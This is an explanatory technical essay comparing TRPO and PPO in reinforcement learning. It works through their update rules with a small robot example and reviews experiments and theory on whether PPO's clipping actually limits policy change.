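F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the action probabilities are to each combination of parameter changes. One way to write it is

F = E[ ∇log π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s)ᵀ ]

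where the average is over the old policy's states and actions. TRPO instead computes the second derivatives of the KL divergence, which cover all possible actions in a state and not just the sampled one. The two versions led to similar rates of improvement in the experiments.

The best d under these models follows from a Lagrange multiplier λ. At the solution, the gradient of the objective must equal λ times the gradient of the constraint, so g = λFd and d = F⁻¹g/λ. Choosing λ so that the step uses the whole limit gives

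d = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g

Computing F⁻¹g directly is impractical for a neural network. TRPO's Atari network has 33,500 parameters, so F has more than 1.1 billion entries. TRPO therefore solves the equation Fx = g with the conjugate gradient algorithm, which only requires multiplying F by one vector at a time. It starts from x = 0 and improves x along a new direction in each iteration, choosing directions that do not undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic it would need at most as many iterations as there are parameters, but Schulman and colleagues found that 10 were enough and that more did not speed up learning.

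A program can multiply F by a vector without storing F. It first calculates how a parameter change in the vector's direction would alter the network's outputs, such as the mean of each motor command. It then multiplies by a small matrix that converts changes in the outputs into KL divergence, and backpropagates the result through the network. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Ten of them would take over 90 per cent of the computation, so TRPO calculates them on a tenth of the data, which reduces their total to about that of one gradient.

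The last stage is a line search. The linear and quadratic models can be wrong at the full step length, so TRPO recalculates the actual surrogate and average divergence on the batch. If the surrogate has not improved or the divergence exceeds δ, it shortens the step by a constant factor and checks again. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that caused a catastrophic loss of performance.

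### Three updates of the robot

The robot from the earlier sections has one parameter, so we can compute TRPO's updates by hand. At the coin-toss policy, g is −0.25 and F is 0.25, so F⁻¹g is −1. With δ = 0.01, the step is −0.283, and the probability of turning right falls from 0.50 to 0.43. We compute the next two updates the same way.

| Update | New probability of turning right | Gain predicted by the surrogate | Actual gain | New return |
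|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.430 | +0.070 | +0.052 | 1.452 |
| 2 | 0.362 | +0.034 | +0.017 | 1.469 |
| 3 | 0.297 | +0.0002 | −0.015 | 1.455 |

The third update lowers the return, although every quantity in the calculation is exact. The average KL divergence is just under 0.01 and equals the maximum because one parameter controls both rooms. The surrogate rises very slightly, so the line search accepts the full step.

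The second update brings the policy almost to its peak, where the gradient is close to zero. TRPO still scales the third step to the full KL limit. Over that distance, the surrogate's error of 3.6α² far exceeds its predicted gain. Replacing the penalty with a constraint is therefore enough by itself to break monotonic improvement. The fourth update turns back towards the peak. Its full step would have a divergence of 0.0104, which is over the limit, so the line search shortens it.

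Classical trust-region methods include a check that TRPO lacks. After each trial step, they divide the actual gain by the predicted gain, reject the step if this ratio is too low, and enlarge or shrink the region based on the ratio. For the robot, the ratios are 0.75, 0.50 and about −68, so the check would reject the third update. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and Wen, 2019) adds this check to an algorithm similar to TRPO. If the returns are exact, accepting only steps with a positive ratio ensures that every accepted step improves the policy.

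In practice, the check needs episodes from the new policy, and their returns are noisy. Zhao and colleagues therefore add the measured standard deviation of the return to the predicted gain when calculating the ratio. This makes the test less sensitive to sampling noise, but the strict guarantee applies only to the version without noise.

### The natural policy gradient

TRPO's direction, F⁻¹g, is the natural policy gradient, which Kakade had introduced in *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2002) to fix a weakness of the ordinary gradient. The ordinary gradient depends on the units of the parameters, so doubling the scale of one parameter changes the path that learning takes, even though the set of available policies stays the same. The natural gradient avoids this by measuring the length of a step by its effect on the action probabilities.

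Kakade showed the difference in a two-state problem. The policy could earn a reward of 1 per step by staying in the first state or 2 per step by staying in the second, which it initially visited a fifth of the time. The ordinary gradient weights each state by its visits, so the policy learned to stay in the first state faster than in the second. Visits to the second state fell to about one in ten million before learning recovered. The natural gradient weighted both states' parameters equally and reached the best policy about ten million times sooner. These calculations used exact gradients. With sampled data, the ordinary gradient would have to be estimated from almost no visits to the better state.

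The natural policy gradient's update is

θ ← θ + c F⁻¹g

with a fixed coefficient c. TRPO uses the same direction, but recalculates the coefficient for every update so that the step has a set KL divergence. With a fixed c, the divergence is about ½c² gᵀF⁻¹g, which grows with the square of the gradient. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would multiply it by 100.

For the robot, c = 0.283 reproduces TRPO's first step. If every reward were ten times as large, the same c would cut the probability of turning right to 0.06, and the return would fall from 14 to 11.3, while TRPO's step would not change. Near the peak, however, the fixed coefficient has an advantage because its steps shrink with the gradient, so the robot approaches the best policy without overshooting.

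*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that natural gradient updates of any step size never lower the return in an idealized case, where gradients are exact and the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state. Each update then multiplies an action's probability by a factor that grows with its advantage, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This makes the new policy's expected advantage over the old one at least zero in every state, which guarantees the result by the performance difference identity. The result doesn't cover the robot's policy or a neural network, because both share parameters between states.

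### The 2015 experiments

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on three simulated robots that had to learn to move forward: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The policies were small neural networks with 364, 4,806 and 8,206 parameters, respectively. Each run had 200 updates. Each update used 50,000 simulated steps for the swimmer and 1 million for the hopper and the walker. All three tasks used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and each learning curve was the average of five runs from random starting points.

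Both versions of TRPO learned all three gaits and found the best solutions in the comparison. The natural policy gradient did well on cart-pole and the swimmer, but it never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward. The researchers tried step coefficients a factor of three apart for it and kept the one with the best final performance, so one careless choice of coefficient does not explain the failure.

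Unlike this natural gradient, TRPO rescaled each step to a set divergence and added a line search. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) later separated these two changes by testing a natural gradient with rescaled steps but no line search, which they called TNPG. The scores are average returns over all of training, with the standard deviation over five runs.

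| Task | Ordinary policy gradient | TNPG | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 92 ± 0.1 | 96 ± 0.2 | 96 ± 0.2 |
| Hopper | 714 ± 29 | 1,155 ± 58 | 1,183 ± 150 |
| Walker | 507 ± 79 | 1,383 ± 108 | 1,194 ± 85 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,183 ± 69 | 1,730 ± 185 | 1,914 ± 120 |

TNPG learned to hop about as well as TRPO and scored higher on the walker. So the 2015 failure probably came from the fixed coefficient rather than the missing line search, although the two studies used different networks and settings. The line search had a smaller benefit. When tuning the algorithms, Duan and colleagues found that TNPG tended to need small steps to avoid collapses, while TRPO could take larger ones. On the swimmer, the best limits were 0.05 for TNPG and 0.1 for TRPO.

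*Fast Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning for Policy Gradients* (2019) argues that strictly enforcing the KL limit is unnecessary once the step size adapts during training. An adaptive version of TNPG learned faster than TRPO and beat it on every task except the walker, where the difference was not significant. But the adaptive version also tuned the discount factor and a setting of the advantage estimator, while TRPO ran with default values, so the result does not isolate the effect of the KL limit.

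Schulman and colleagues also trained TRPO on seven Atari games, using only the screen images as input. The network had 33,500 parameters, and 500 updates took about 30 hours on a 16-core computer. Single-path TRPO scored higher than deep Q-learning, then the best-known method for these games, on four of the seven. On Breakout, it scored 11 points, while deep Q-learning scored 168. The researchers ran each version once per game and warned that scores varied substantially between runs, so the results show that TRPO can train an image-based policy but are weak evidence for ranking the methods.

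### The worst-case loss of one step

Achiam and colleagues used their average bound to derive a limit on how much an update can reduce performance. The limit applies to TRPO's kind of update if the update solves the constrained problem exactly. An exact solution cannot lower the surrogate, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option. Achiam and colleagues measure the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one, whereas TRPO measures it from the old to the new, but Pinsker's inequality holds in both directions.

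With TRPO's settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the cap on the loss is about 1,400 times M_new, the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state. If M_new is 0.1, the cap is 140, which is more than the whole range of returns (100) when rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. To lower the cap to 1, δ would have to be about 0.0000005, which is 20,000 times smaller than the value used in the experiments.

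In the robot example, the bound is far above the true loss. In the third update, M_new is 0.26 and γ is 0.9, which gives a worst-case loss of 3.3. The robot's return was 1.47 and cannot go below zero, and the actual loss was 0.015. Achiam and colleagues say the result makes the previously heuristic choice of trust region principled. It does show that the possible loss shrinks as δ does, but at ordinary settings it offers no useful protection against a bad update.

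### What a few thousand samples reveal

The theory gives TRPO so little protection that its reliability depends on how well its estimates work in practice. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured this for TRPO and PPO on simulated hopping, walking and humanoid robots. It used 2,048 steps per update, a common choice, and KL limits between 0.04 and 0.13 for TRPO. The 2015 TRPO experiments used a smaller KL limit and, for the hopper and the walker, almost 500 times as much data per update.

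Ilyas and colleagues first tested the gradient estimates. They froze a policy during training, estimated its gradient several times from separate batches, and compared the results with a nearly exact gradient computed from up to ten million states and actions. With about 2,000 samples, the estimates correlated poorly with the nearly exact gradient, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative. The estimates got worse as training went on and were worst for the humanoid, the hardest task. The parameter steps computed from these gradients had the same problem.

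The estimated advantages were also unreliable because they depended on a second neural network that predicted the value of each state, and its predictions were off by about 50 per cent on the walking task. Subtracting these predictions still made the gradients less noisy. Policies trained without any such correction received just over a tenth as much reward.

Finally, the researchers moved the policy along the direction of its update and compared the surrogate with the true reward, which they estimated from a million samples at each point. Early in training, the two rose together. Later, steps that increased the surrogate often reduced the true reward. The paper shows this in plots from selected moments in training but does not report how many updates made the policy worse.

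For TRPO, much of the mismatch came from the small batches. When the researchers computed its updates from several orders of magnitude more data, the surrogate followed the true reward much more closely. PPO's updates still lowered the true reward. TRPO's line search cannot detect errors caused by a small batch, because it tests each step on the same batch that produced the step. A few lucky episodes can make an action look better than it is, and a step that favors the action will then pass the test.

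The measurements help explain what Schulman and colleagues could mean by writing that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". Their evidence was learning curves, each averaged over five runs, mostly with very large batches. An average can rise steadily while individual runs go up and down. Ilyas and colleagues found that 2,000 samples were too few to tell good policies near the current one from bad ones, so a trainer using that many could not check whether even a single update had helped. The policies Ilyas and colleagues trained still improved over hundreds of updates, because steps only slightly better than random add up. The phrase is therefore best read as a claim about the trend over many updates, not about any particular update. That trend depends on the task, the batch size and δ.

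## How does PPO limit an update, and does the limit hold?

PPO changes the surrogate objective so that moving a sampled action's probability ratio further outside a set interval does not increase the objective. An ordinary optimizer can then train the network without TRPO's Fisher matrix, conjugate gradients or line search. But the new objective only removes the incentive for large changes. PPO does not constrain the divergence between the old and new policies, and in practice the probability ratios do leave the interval.

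### The clipped objective

An action with probability ratio r and estimated advantage A contributes rA to TRPO's surrogate. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues replaced this product with

min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

and averaged the result over the batch. The clip function leaves r alone inside the interval and otherwise returns the nearer end of it. With ε = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Outside it, there are four cases.

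| Advantage | Ratio | rA | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the ratio |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the ratio |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

The gradient vanishes once a good action has become more than 20 per cent more likely, or a bad action more than 20 per cent less likely. If the policy has moved the wrong way, making a good action less likely or a bad one more likely, the gradient keeps its full strength and pushes the policy back.

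The minimum makes this correction possible. With the clipped term alone, the gradient would be zero in all four cases, so it would not raise the probability of a good action whose ratio had fallen to 0.7. Wang, He and colleagues (2020) tested PPO without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and this version failed on all their simulated robot tasks.

### One full update

PPO first runs several copies of the old policy in parallel for a fixed number of steps. A value network, which predicts the return from each state, then helps to estimate the advantage of every sampled action. The usual method, generalized advantage estimation, starts from the surprise at each step:

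uₜ = reward + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then adds up the surprises that follow an action, giving later ones less weight:

Aₜ = uₜ + γλuₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²uₜ₊₂ + …

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, commonly 0.95. When λ is 0, the estimate depends on one reward and the value network's predictions. When it is 1, the estimate uses all the rewards in the segment, which makes it noisier but less dependent on the network.

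Next, PPO shuffles the batch, divides it into minibatches and takes a gradient step on each. It repeats this for several epochs, or passes over the batch. A batch of 2,048 timesteps, with ten epochs and minibatches of 64, would give 320 gradient steps. The advantages and the old probabilities stay fixed throughout, while the ratios change with every gradient step. After the last epoch, the new policy becomes the old policy and collects the next batch.

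If the policy and the value function share a network, the objective also subtracts the value function's squared error. It can include a bonus for entropy, a measure of the policy's randomness, to encourage exploration.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Schulman and colleagues also proposed a version of PPO with a KL penalty in place of clipping. It maximizes the average of

rA − β KL(old‖new)

and changes β after each update. If the measured divergence is more than 1.5 times a chosen target, β doubles. If it is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves. With a target of 0.01, for example, β stays the same as long as the divergence falls between about 0.0067 and 0.015.

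This rule avoids the difficulty of choosing a fixed coefficient, which had led TRPO to use a constraint. But it changes β only after an update, so an update that moves the policy too far is kept, and the larger β applies to the next one. Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw divergences far from the target, but they report that these were rare and that β adjusted quickly.

### A lower bound on the wrong quantity

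The introduction to the PPO paper describes the clipped objective as a lower bound on the performance of the policy. The derivation supports a weaker statement, which the paper gives later: the clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped one. The minimum of two numbers cannot exceed either of them, so for any batch

clipped objective ≤ surrogate

TRPO's theorem guarantees that the return is at least the surrogate minus a penalty. Without the penalty, the surrogate can be higher than the return, and so can PPO's clipped objective. Clipping subtracts nothing while the probability ratio stays inside the clipping interval, whereas the theorem's penalty applies to any change in the policy, however small.

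In the robot example from the earlier sections, the old policy turns right with probability 0.5 in both rooms, and the new one does so with probability 0.5 − α. As long as α is at most 0.1, every ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the clipped objective equals the surrogate, 1.4 + α. Above 0.1, the storeroom's samples stop contributing to the gradient. The remaining gradient, from the hall's samples, points towards turning right more often, so increasing α lowers the objective, which is now 1.58 − 0.8α. The objective therefore peaks at α = 0.1, where the predicted return is 1.5 and the true return is 1.464.

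Suppose the robot maximizes the clipped objective exactly at every update, with exact advantages.

| Update | New probability of turning right | Predicted gain | Actual gain | New return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | +0.100 | +0.064 | 1.464 |
| 2 | 0.320 | +0.022 | −0.001 | 1.463 |
| 3 | 0.384 | +0.019 | +0.004 | 1.468 |
| 4 | 0.307 | +0.013 | −0.009 | 1.459 |

The second and fourth updates lower the return. Like TRPO, the clipped objective allows a full-sized step even when the robot's policy is nearly optimal, so the updates keep overshooting the optimum. The drops in return are small, but they rule out a general guarantee of monotonic improvement.

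### The 2017 comparison

Schulman and colleagues compared several limits with no limit on the same seven robot tasks. The average score of −0.39 mentioned in the first section is their result without a limit. They ran each setting three times per task, for 21 runs of a million steps of experience each. As before, a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

| Limit on the update | Settings | Average scores |
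|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, **0.82**, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, **0.74**, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, **0.72**, 0.69 |

All of the limits did much better than no limit, but the ranking among them is less certain. Clipping with ε = 0.3 scored below the best version of each penalty, and the paper reports no measure of variation between runs. The researchers also kept every setting except the strength of the limit fixed, including the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show how well PPO without a limit would do at a learning rate chosen for it.

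### Why clipping cannot confine the policy

At the start of an update, the new policy equals the old one, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the first gradient step is therefore the same as a step on the unclipped surrogate. The size of that step depends on the optimizer and the steepness of the surrogate, not on ε. If a trainer takes only one gradient step per batch, clipping never has an effect.

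With a step size of 8, the robot's first gradient step moves θ from 0 to −2, and the probability of turning right drops from 0.5 to 0.12. The ratio for turning right is then 0.24, far below the limit of 0.8. TRPO's line search would have shortened this step. In PPO, the storeroom's samples now have zero gradients, so they can't reverse it. The hall's samples push θ the other way, so further epochs would partly undo the step. If the storeroom were the only state, the policy would stay where the first step left it. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, and that a policy can step irreversibly far beyond the region where gradients are nonzero.

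In later steps, clipping removes a sample's own gradient, but the sample's ratio still changes when gradients from other samples change the shared parameters. Wang and colleagues proved that a small enough step moves a ratio already past its limit further out if the gradient of the whole objective pushes it that way. They checked a million samples and found this condition in 25 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Optimizers with momentum can also push a ratio further out, because they continue partly in the direction of earlier gradients.

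*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) analysed a two-state example of this. Suppose a network describes each state by a single number, 1 for state x and 3 for state y, and uses the same weights in both to choose between two actions. One action is good in both states and starts with a probability of 0.5. With ε = 0.2, the samples from y stop raising the action's probability once it reaches 0.6 in y. But the samples from x keep raising it in both states until it reaches 0.6 in x. By then it is 0.77 in y, a ratio of 1.54.

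Even if every sampled ratio stayed within its limit, the KL divergence could still be arbitrarily large. Suppose a state has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the batch contains only the first. If the update changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the sampled action's ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is infinite. Wang and colleagues proved that limiting the sampled ratios fails to limit the divergence whenever there are at least three actions, and also for continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution.

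Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Simple Policy Optimization* that this is an extreme case with a single sample. Over a large batch, the average distance of the ratios from 1 is twice the average total variation distance, by the identity Queeney and colleagues proved. If every ratio stayed within 0.2 of 1, the total variation distance could not exceed 0.1. That would be a real limit on the policy, but it would not restore the theorem's guarantee, because 0.1 is 400 times the largest distance with a guaranteed improvement in the earlier example with γ = 0.99.

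### How far the policy moves in practice

Wang and colleagues measured the probability ratios between the new and old policies at the end of PPO's updates, with ε = 0.2. On the hopper, the walker and a reaching task, over 30 per cent of the ratios lay outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task.

Engstrom and colleagues made similar measurements on the humanoid, using tuned settings for each algorithm. The largest ratio in a batch regularly exceeded PPO's limit, but the average KL divergence stayed below 0.07, the limit they had set for TRPO. Results were similar on held-out states and actions. TRPO's updates also produced ratios outside PPO's interval, even though their average divergence stayed within TRPO's limit.

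An update with a small average divergence can still produce many large ratios. Suppose a policy draws a motor command from a normal distribution, and an update shifts the mean by 0.2 standard deviations in every state. The KL divergence is 0.02, about the value Schulman and colleagues measured after PPO's first update on the hopper. Yet about 31 per cent of the sampled ratios would lie outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2, and the largest of 2,048 would typically be about 2. The share of ratios outside the interval is therefore, by itself, a poor measure of whether an update was dangerous. Ratios above 4 are harder to explain this way and suggest larger changes in some states.

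How the divergence changed during training also depended on more than the clipped objective. Engstrom and colleagues compared standard PPO with a version that had the same objective but lacked implementation details such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate. The divergence rose over training in that version, but in standard PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell.

Researchers disagree about whether PPO needs clipping. Wang and colleagues found that PPO failed on all tasks when they removed clipping or widened ε to 0.6. Engstrom and colleagues found that a tuned version without clipping often matched standard PPO's rewards. Learning rates probably explain much of the conflict. On the walker, hopper and humanoid tasks, Engstrom and colleagues' tuning gave the unclipped version a policy learning rate about five to eight times smaller than standard PPO's. Wang and colleagues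 list only one learning rate for their simulated robots. Clipping may therefore help mainly by letting PPO use a learning rate that would otherwise be too high.

### Stronger limits

A clipped sample has no gradient to bring its ratio back into the interval. One remedy is the rollback method of Wang and colleagues, which reverses the slope of the objective outside the interval, so that the gradient pulls a ratio of 1.3 on a good action back towards 1.2. They proved that if this pull were infinitely strong, an exact maximizer would keep every ratio inside the interval. In most of their robot experiments, the pull was 0.3 times as strong as the original gradient.

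A second change tests the KL divergence in the sampled state instead of the ratio. The gradient vanishes once the divergence passes a limit, typically 0.035. This test accounts for actions missing from the batch, but nothing pulls the policy back once it has passed the limit. Truly PPO combines the two ideas by applying a KL penalty only when the divergence has passed the limit and the sample's contribution to the objective has improved. The scores below are average rewards over the last 40 per cent of training episodes, with ten runs per method.

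| Task | PPO | Rollback | KL test | Truly PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,621 | 7,344 | 6,511 | 6,857 |
| Walker | 3,276 | 3,850 | 3,635 | 4,085 |
| Hopper | 2,849 | 3,014 | 2,963 | 3,264 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,600 | 4,618 | 5,047 | 5,159 |
| Swimmer | 100 | 116 | 99 | 94 |
| Reacher | −6.7 | −7.8 | −6.4 | −6.4 |

Truly PPO did better than PPO on every task except the swimmer, with the clearest gains on the walker and the hopper. It reached a reward of 3,000 on the walker after about 244,000 steps, compared with 454,000 for PPO.

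Wang and colleagues state that Truly PPO guarantees monotonic improvement, but they prove this for a different version from the one they tested. The version in the proof uses the maximum divergence over all states and sets the penalty coefficient to the constant from TRPO's theorem. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, that constant is 39,600, or 396 when the objective is an average over samples. The experiments used a coefficient of 5 and the divergence in each sampled state. Their better scores are evidence for a firmer limit, but can't be attributed to the guarantee.

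A simpler fix is to stop early. OpenAI's teaching implementation allows up to 80 gradient steps per batch, but stops when the average KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold, with a default target of 0.01. This prevents gradual drift over many steps, but not a single step that goes too far, because the program checks the divergence only after taking the step and doesn't undo it.

*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) drops clipping altogether. Its algorithm, ESPO, takes repeated steps on the plain surrogate and stops when the average distance of the ratios from 1 passes a threshold. That average estimates, up to a factor of two, the distance in the average bound by Achiam and colleagues. The threshold replaces both the clip width and the fixed number of epochs.

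Simple Policy Optimization, or SPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, keeps PPO's training loop and changes only the objective, to

rA − |A| (r − 1)² / (2ε)

This objective peaks at r = 1 + ε for a good action and at r = 1 − ε for a bad one. With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, its slope is −0.5 at a ratio of 1.3 and −4 at a ratio of 2, while PPO's is zero at both. Gradients from other samples can still push a ratio past the peak, but the opposing gradient grows as the ratio moves further away.

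Xie and colleagues compared SPO with PPO on six simulated robot tasks, using policy networks of three and seven layers and five runs for each combination. They recorded the largest batch average of |r − 1| during training. With seven layers, this maximum ranged from 113 to 4,019 across the tasks for PPO and never exceeded 0.2 for SPO. SPO also earned higher returns than PPO on all six tasks at that depth. On one task, PPO's return fell from 5,323 with three layers to 1,003 with seven, while SPO's fell from 4,911 to 4,673.

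With three layers, PPO had a higher return than SPO on three of the six tasks, and its largest average deviation on those tasks was below 0.23. On another task, the deviation reached 2,547, but PPO's return was only 6 per cent below SPO's. Extreme ratios therefore do not always make a policy perform badly. The researchers kept all other settings the same when they deepened the networks, so a lower learning rate might have prevented some of PPO's failures.

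Tan and colleagues questioned whether PPO stops each update at the right point. They treated the whole change in parameters from one PPO update as a single step and multiplied it by a factor tuned between 0.1 and 4, where 1 gives standard PPO. Compared with a heavily tuned PPO baseline, with 64 runs per task, tuning the factor improved performance by 5 to 10 per cent on two of three groups of tasks but not on the third.

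### The defence from mirror learning

The results so far suggest that PPO works for reasons other than a trust region. In *Mirror Learning*, Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022) offer a theoretical reason. They define a drift as any measure of policy change that is never negative and has zero value and zero slope at the old policy. A mirror-learning update maximizes the new policy's expected advantage minus the drift. They prove that such updates never lower the return and that the returns converge to the best possible return.

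The clipped objective fits this form, because it equals the unclipped surrogate minus

E[ max(0, (r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)) · A) ]

where the average is over the old policy's actions. For a good action with A = 1 and r = 1.3, the subtracted term is 0.1, which turns 1.3 into 1.2. Inside the interval it is zero, so it meets the definition of a drift. Kuba and colleagues conclude that PPO is "a rigorous instance of mirror learning" and inherits its guarantees.

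The proof treats each state separately. If a new policy had a negative expected advantage in some state, copying the old policy's behaviour in that state alone would raise the objective. A policy that maximizes the objective exactly therefore has an expected advantage of at least zero in every state. The performance difference identity then implies that its return is no lower than the old policy's.

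This argument requires exact advantages, an exact maximum and the freedom to change the policy in one state without affecting any other. The robot does not have that freedom, so exact maximization lowers the return in two of the four PPO updates in the table. A neural network does not have it either, because it shares parameters between states. The theorem therefore does not cover PPO as people run it, although Kuba and colleagues say that their framework covers the algorithm's practical form.

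The mirror learning guarantee also does not depend on small steps. A drift that is zero everywhere meets the definition, and it reduces the update to ordinary policy iteration, which can replace the entire policy at once. Clipping allows similar jumps. If the robot could set its behaviour in the storeroom independently of its behaviour elsewhere, the clipped objective would be the same for any probability of turning right from 0 to 0.4, so an exact maximizer might never turn right there again. Mirror learning gives a reason why clipping need not prevent improvement in an ideal setting, but no reason to prefer a limit on the update.

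The empirical support is also indirect. Kuba and colleagues tested their theorem on three small games, with one run per algorithm. They used drifts based on KL divergence and other distances, but not PPO's clipping term. They also argue that the adaptive KL penalty failed because its jumps in β violate the definition of a drift, while a fixed β satisfies it. But the 2017 comparison doesn't fit this explanation, since the best adaptive penalty scored 0.74, slightly more than the best fixed penalty at 0.72.

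### What convergence proofs establish

Two analyses from 2026 allow for shared parameters and repeated steps on one batch, but reach weaker conclusions. In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) set aside the connection to TRPO. They treat each PPO update as one correct policy gradient step followed by increasingly biased ones, and prove that the bias is at most proportional to how far the parameters have moved since the data was collected.

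With exact gradients, K steps per batch, N batches and a small enough step size η, they show that

smallest ‖∇J‖² ≤ 2D/(ηNK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6

where D is the initial distance from the best return, and R and G are constants of the problem. More steps per batch shrink the first term because they extract more progress from the same data. They also enlarge the second term, roughly in proportion to K². The result shows that training reaches a point where the return is nearly flat, to within an error that depends on η and K. Individual updates may still lower the return. The proof also uses a simplified form of clipping, which removes a sample's gradient outside the interval regardless of the sign of its advantage.

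In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyze PPO with its actual clipping rule and a value network that learns alongside the policy. Clipping does not provide the bound on policy change that their proof needs, so they assume a separate limit on the average KL divergence at every gradient step. They also assume a minimum probability for every relevant action. They again show that training reaches policies where small parameter changes barely affect the return, but errors remain even after long training if the batch size and the KL limit stay fixed.

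In this analysis, clipping adds an error term to the bound that is proportional to the KL limit times (1 + 1/ε)². The factor (1 + 1/ε)² is 36 at ε = 0.2 and 121 at ε = 0.1. This doesn't show that a narrower clipping interval performs worse, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not extend to unrestricted PPO with neural networks.

### When the network stops telling states apart

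Moalla and colleagues found a failure that clipping does not prevent and may become unable to counteract. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots and tracked the last hidden layer of the policy network, whose activity represents the current state. They mainly measured how many independent directions were needed to capture 99 per cent of the variation in that activity. This number fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot experiments, which tested each robot with two types of network unit. Performance eventually collapsed in three games and on three of the four robots.

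As the representation narrows, the network encodes different states more similarly and their gradients align. Samples from one state then change the policy in other states, including those where clipping has already removed the gradient. The two-state example above is the extreme case, where a single number represents each state. In the experiments, the ratios that fell below the clipping interval were far below it around the time of collapse. While the representation was still rich, its quality did not correlate significantly with the size of these violations. The mechanism therefore explains the collapse better than it explains the ordinary violations that Wang and colleagues measured.

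Policies collapsed sooner with more epochs per batch, but they also collapsed with fewer epochs when training lasted long enough. The collapsed policies chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. They did not recover, because the networks had lost much of their ability to learn new outputs.

Moalla and colleagues then penalized changes in the network's internal activity since the last data collection, much as a KL penalty limits changes in its action probabilities. In 15 runs per game, with different numbers of epochs, this prevented the collapse on two Atari games and reduced the ratio violations. They did not tune the penalty's strength. Their networks were fairly small, had no normalization layers, and were not transformers, so the frequency of collapse may be quite different in large language models, which are transformers.

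## Why did PPO replace TRPO?

PPO may have replaced TRPO because it is easier to build and scale, earns more reward, or has better theory behind it. Its first adopters gave the first two reasons. In July 2017, the month the PPO paper appeared, OpenAI announced that PPO had become its default reinforcement learning algorithm "because of its ease of use and good performance".

### Early adopters

The version of PPO with an adaptive KL penalty predates the PPO paper. Schulman presented it in a 2016 conference tutorial with Pieter Abbeel. Heess, TB and colleagues at DeepMind built on that version in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), training simulated bodies to run, jump and crouch through obstacle courses.

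Heess and colleagues first compared their distributed PPO with TRPO on a two-legged walker, a humanoid, and an arm that had to remember where a target had been. PPO earned about the same reward as TRPO in less time, and adding machines reduced the time further. They warn that the algorithms ran in different code bases, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Their PPO also had no clipping, so the clipped objective was not why DeepMind adopted PPO. This version penalized the KL divergence, added a further penalty once the divergence exceeded twice its target, and ended the update early at four times the target.

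The largest early use of PPO was in Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI Five's network had 159 million parameters, about 4,700 times as many as TRPO's Atari network, and the policy and value function shared most of them. At the peak, each step of the Adam optimizer used the average of gradients from 1,536 graphics processors. Each processor computed its gradient from 1,920 timesteps, so each step used nearly 3 million timesteps in total.

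Berner and colleagues explain in a footnote why they chose PPO. Early in the project, they considered other policy gradient methods, Q-learning and evolutionary strategies, and PPO was the first to show any learning progress. They don't say whether TRPO was among the alternatives, and they report no scores from those trials.

### What a TRPO update costs

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues give practical reasons for replacing TRPO. PPO needs only ordinary gradients, can be added to an existing policy gradient program by changing a few lines, and can take many minibatch steps on the same data. They also say TRPO is incompatible with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and with networks shared by the policy and value function.

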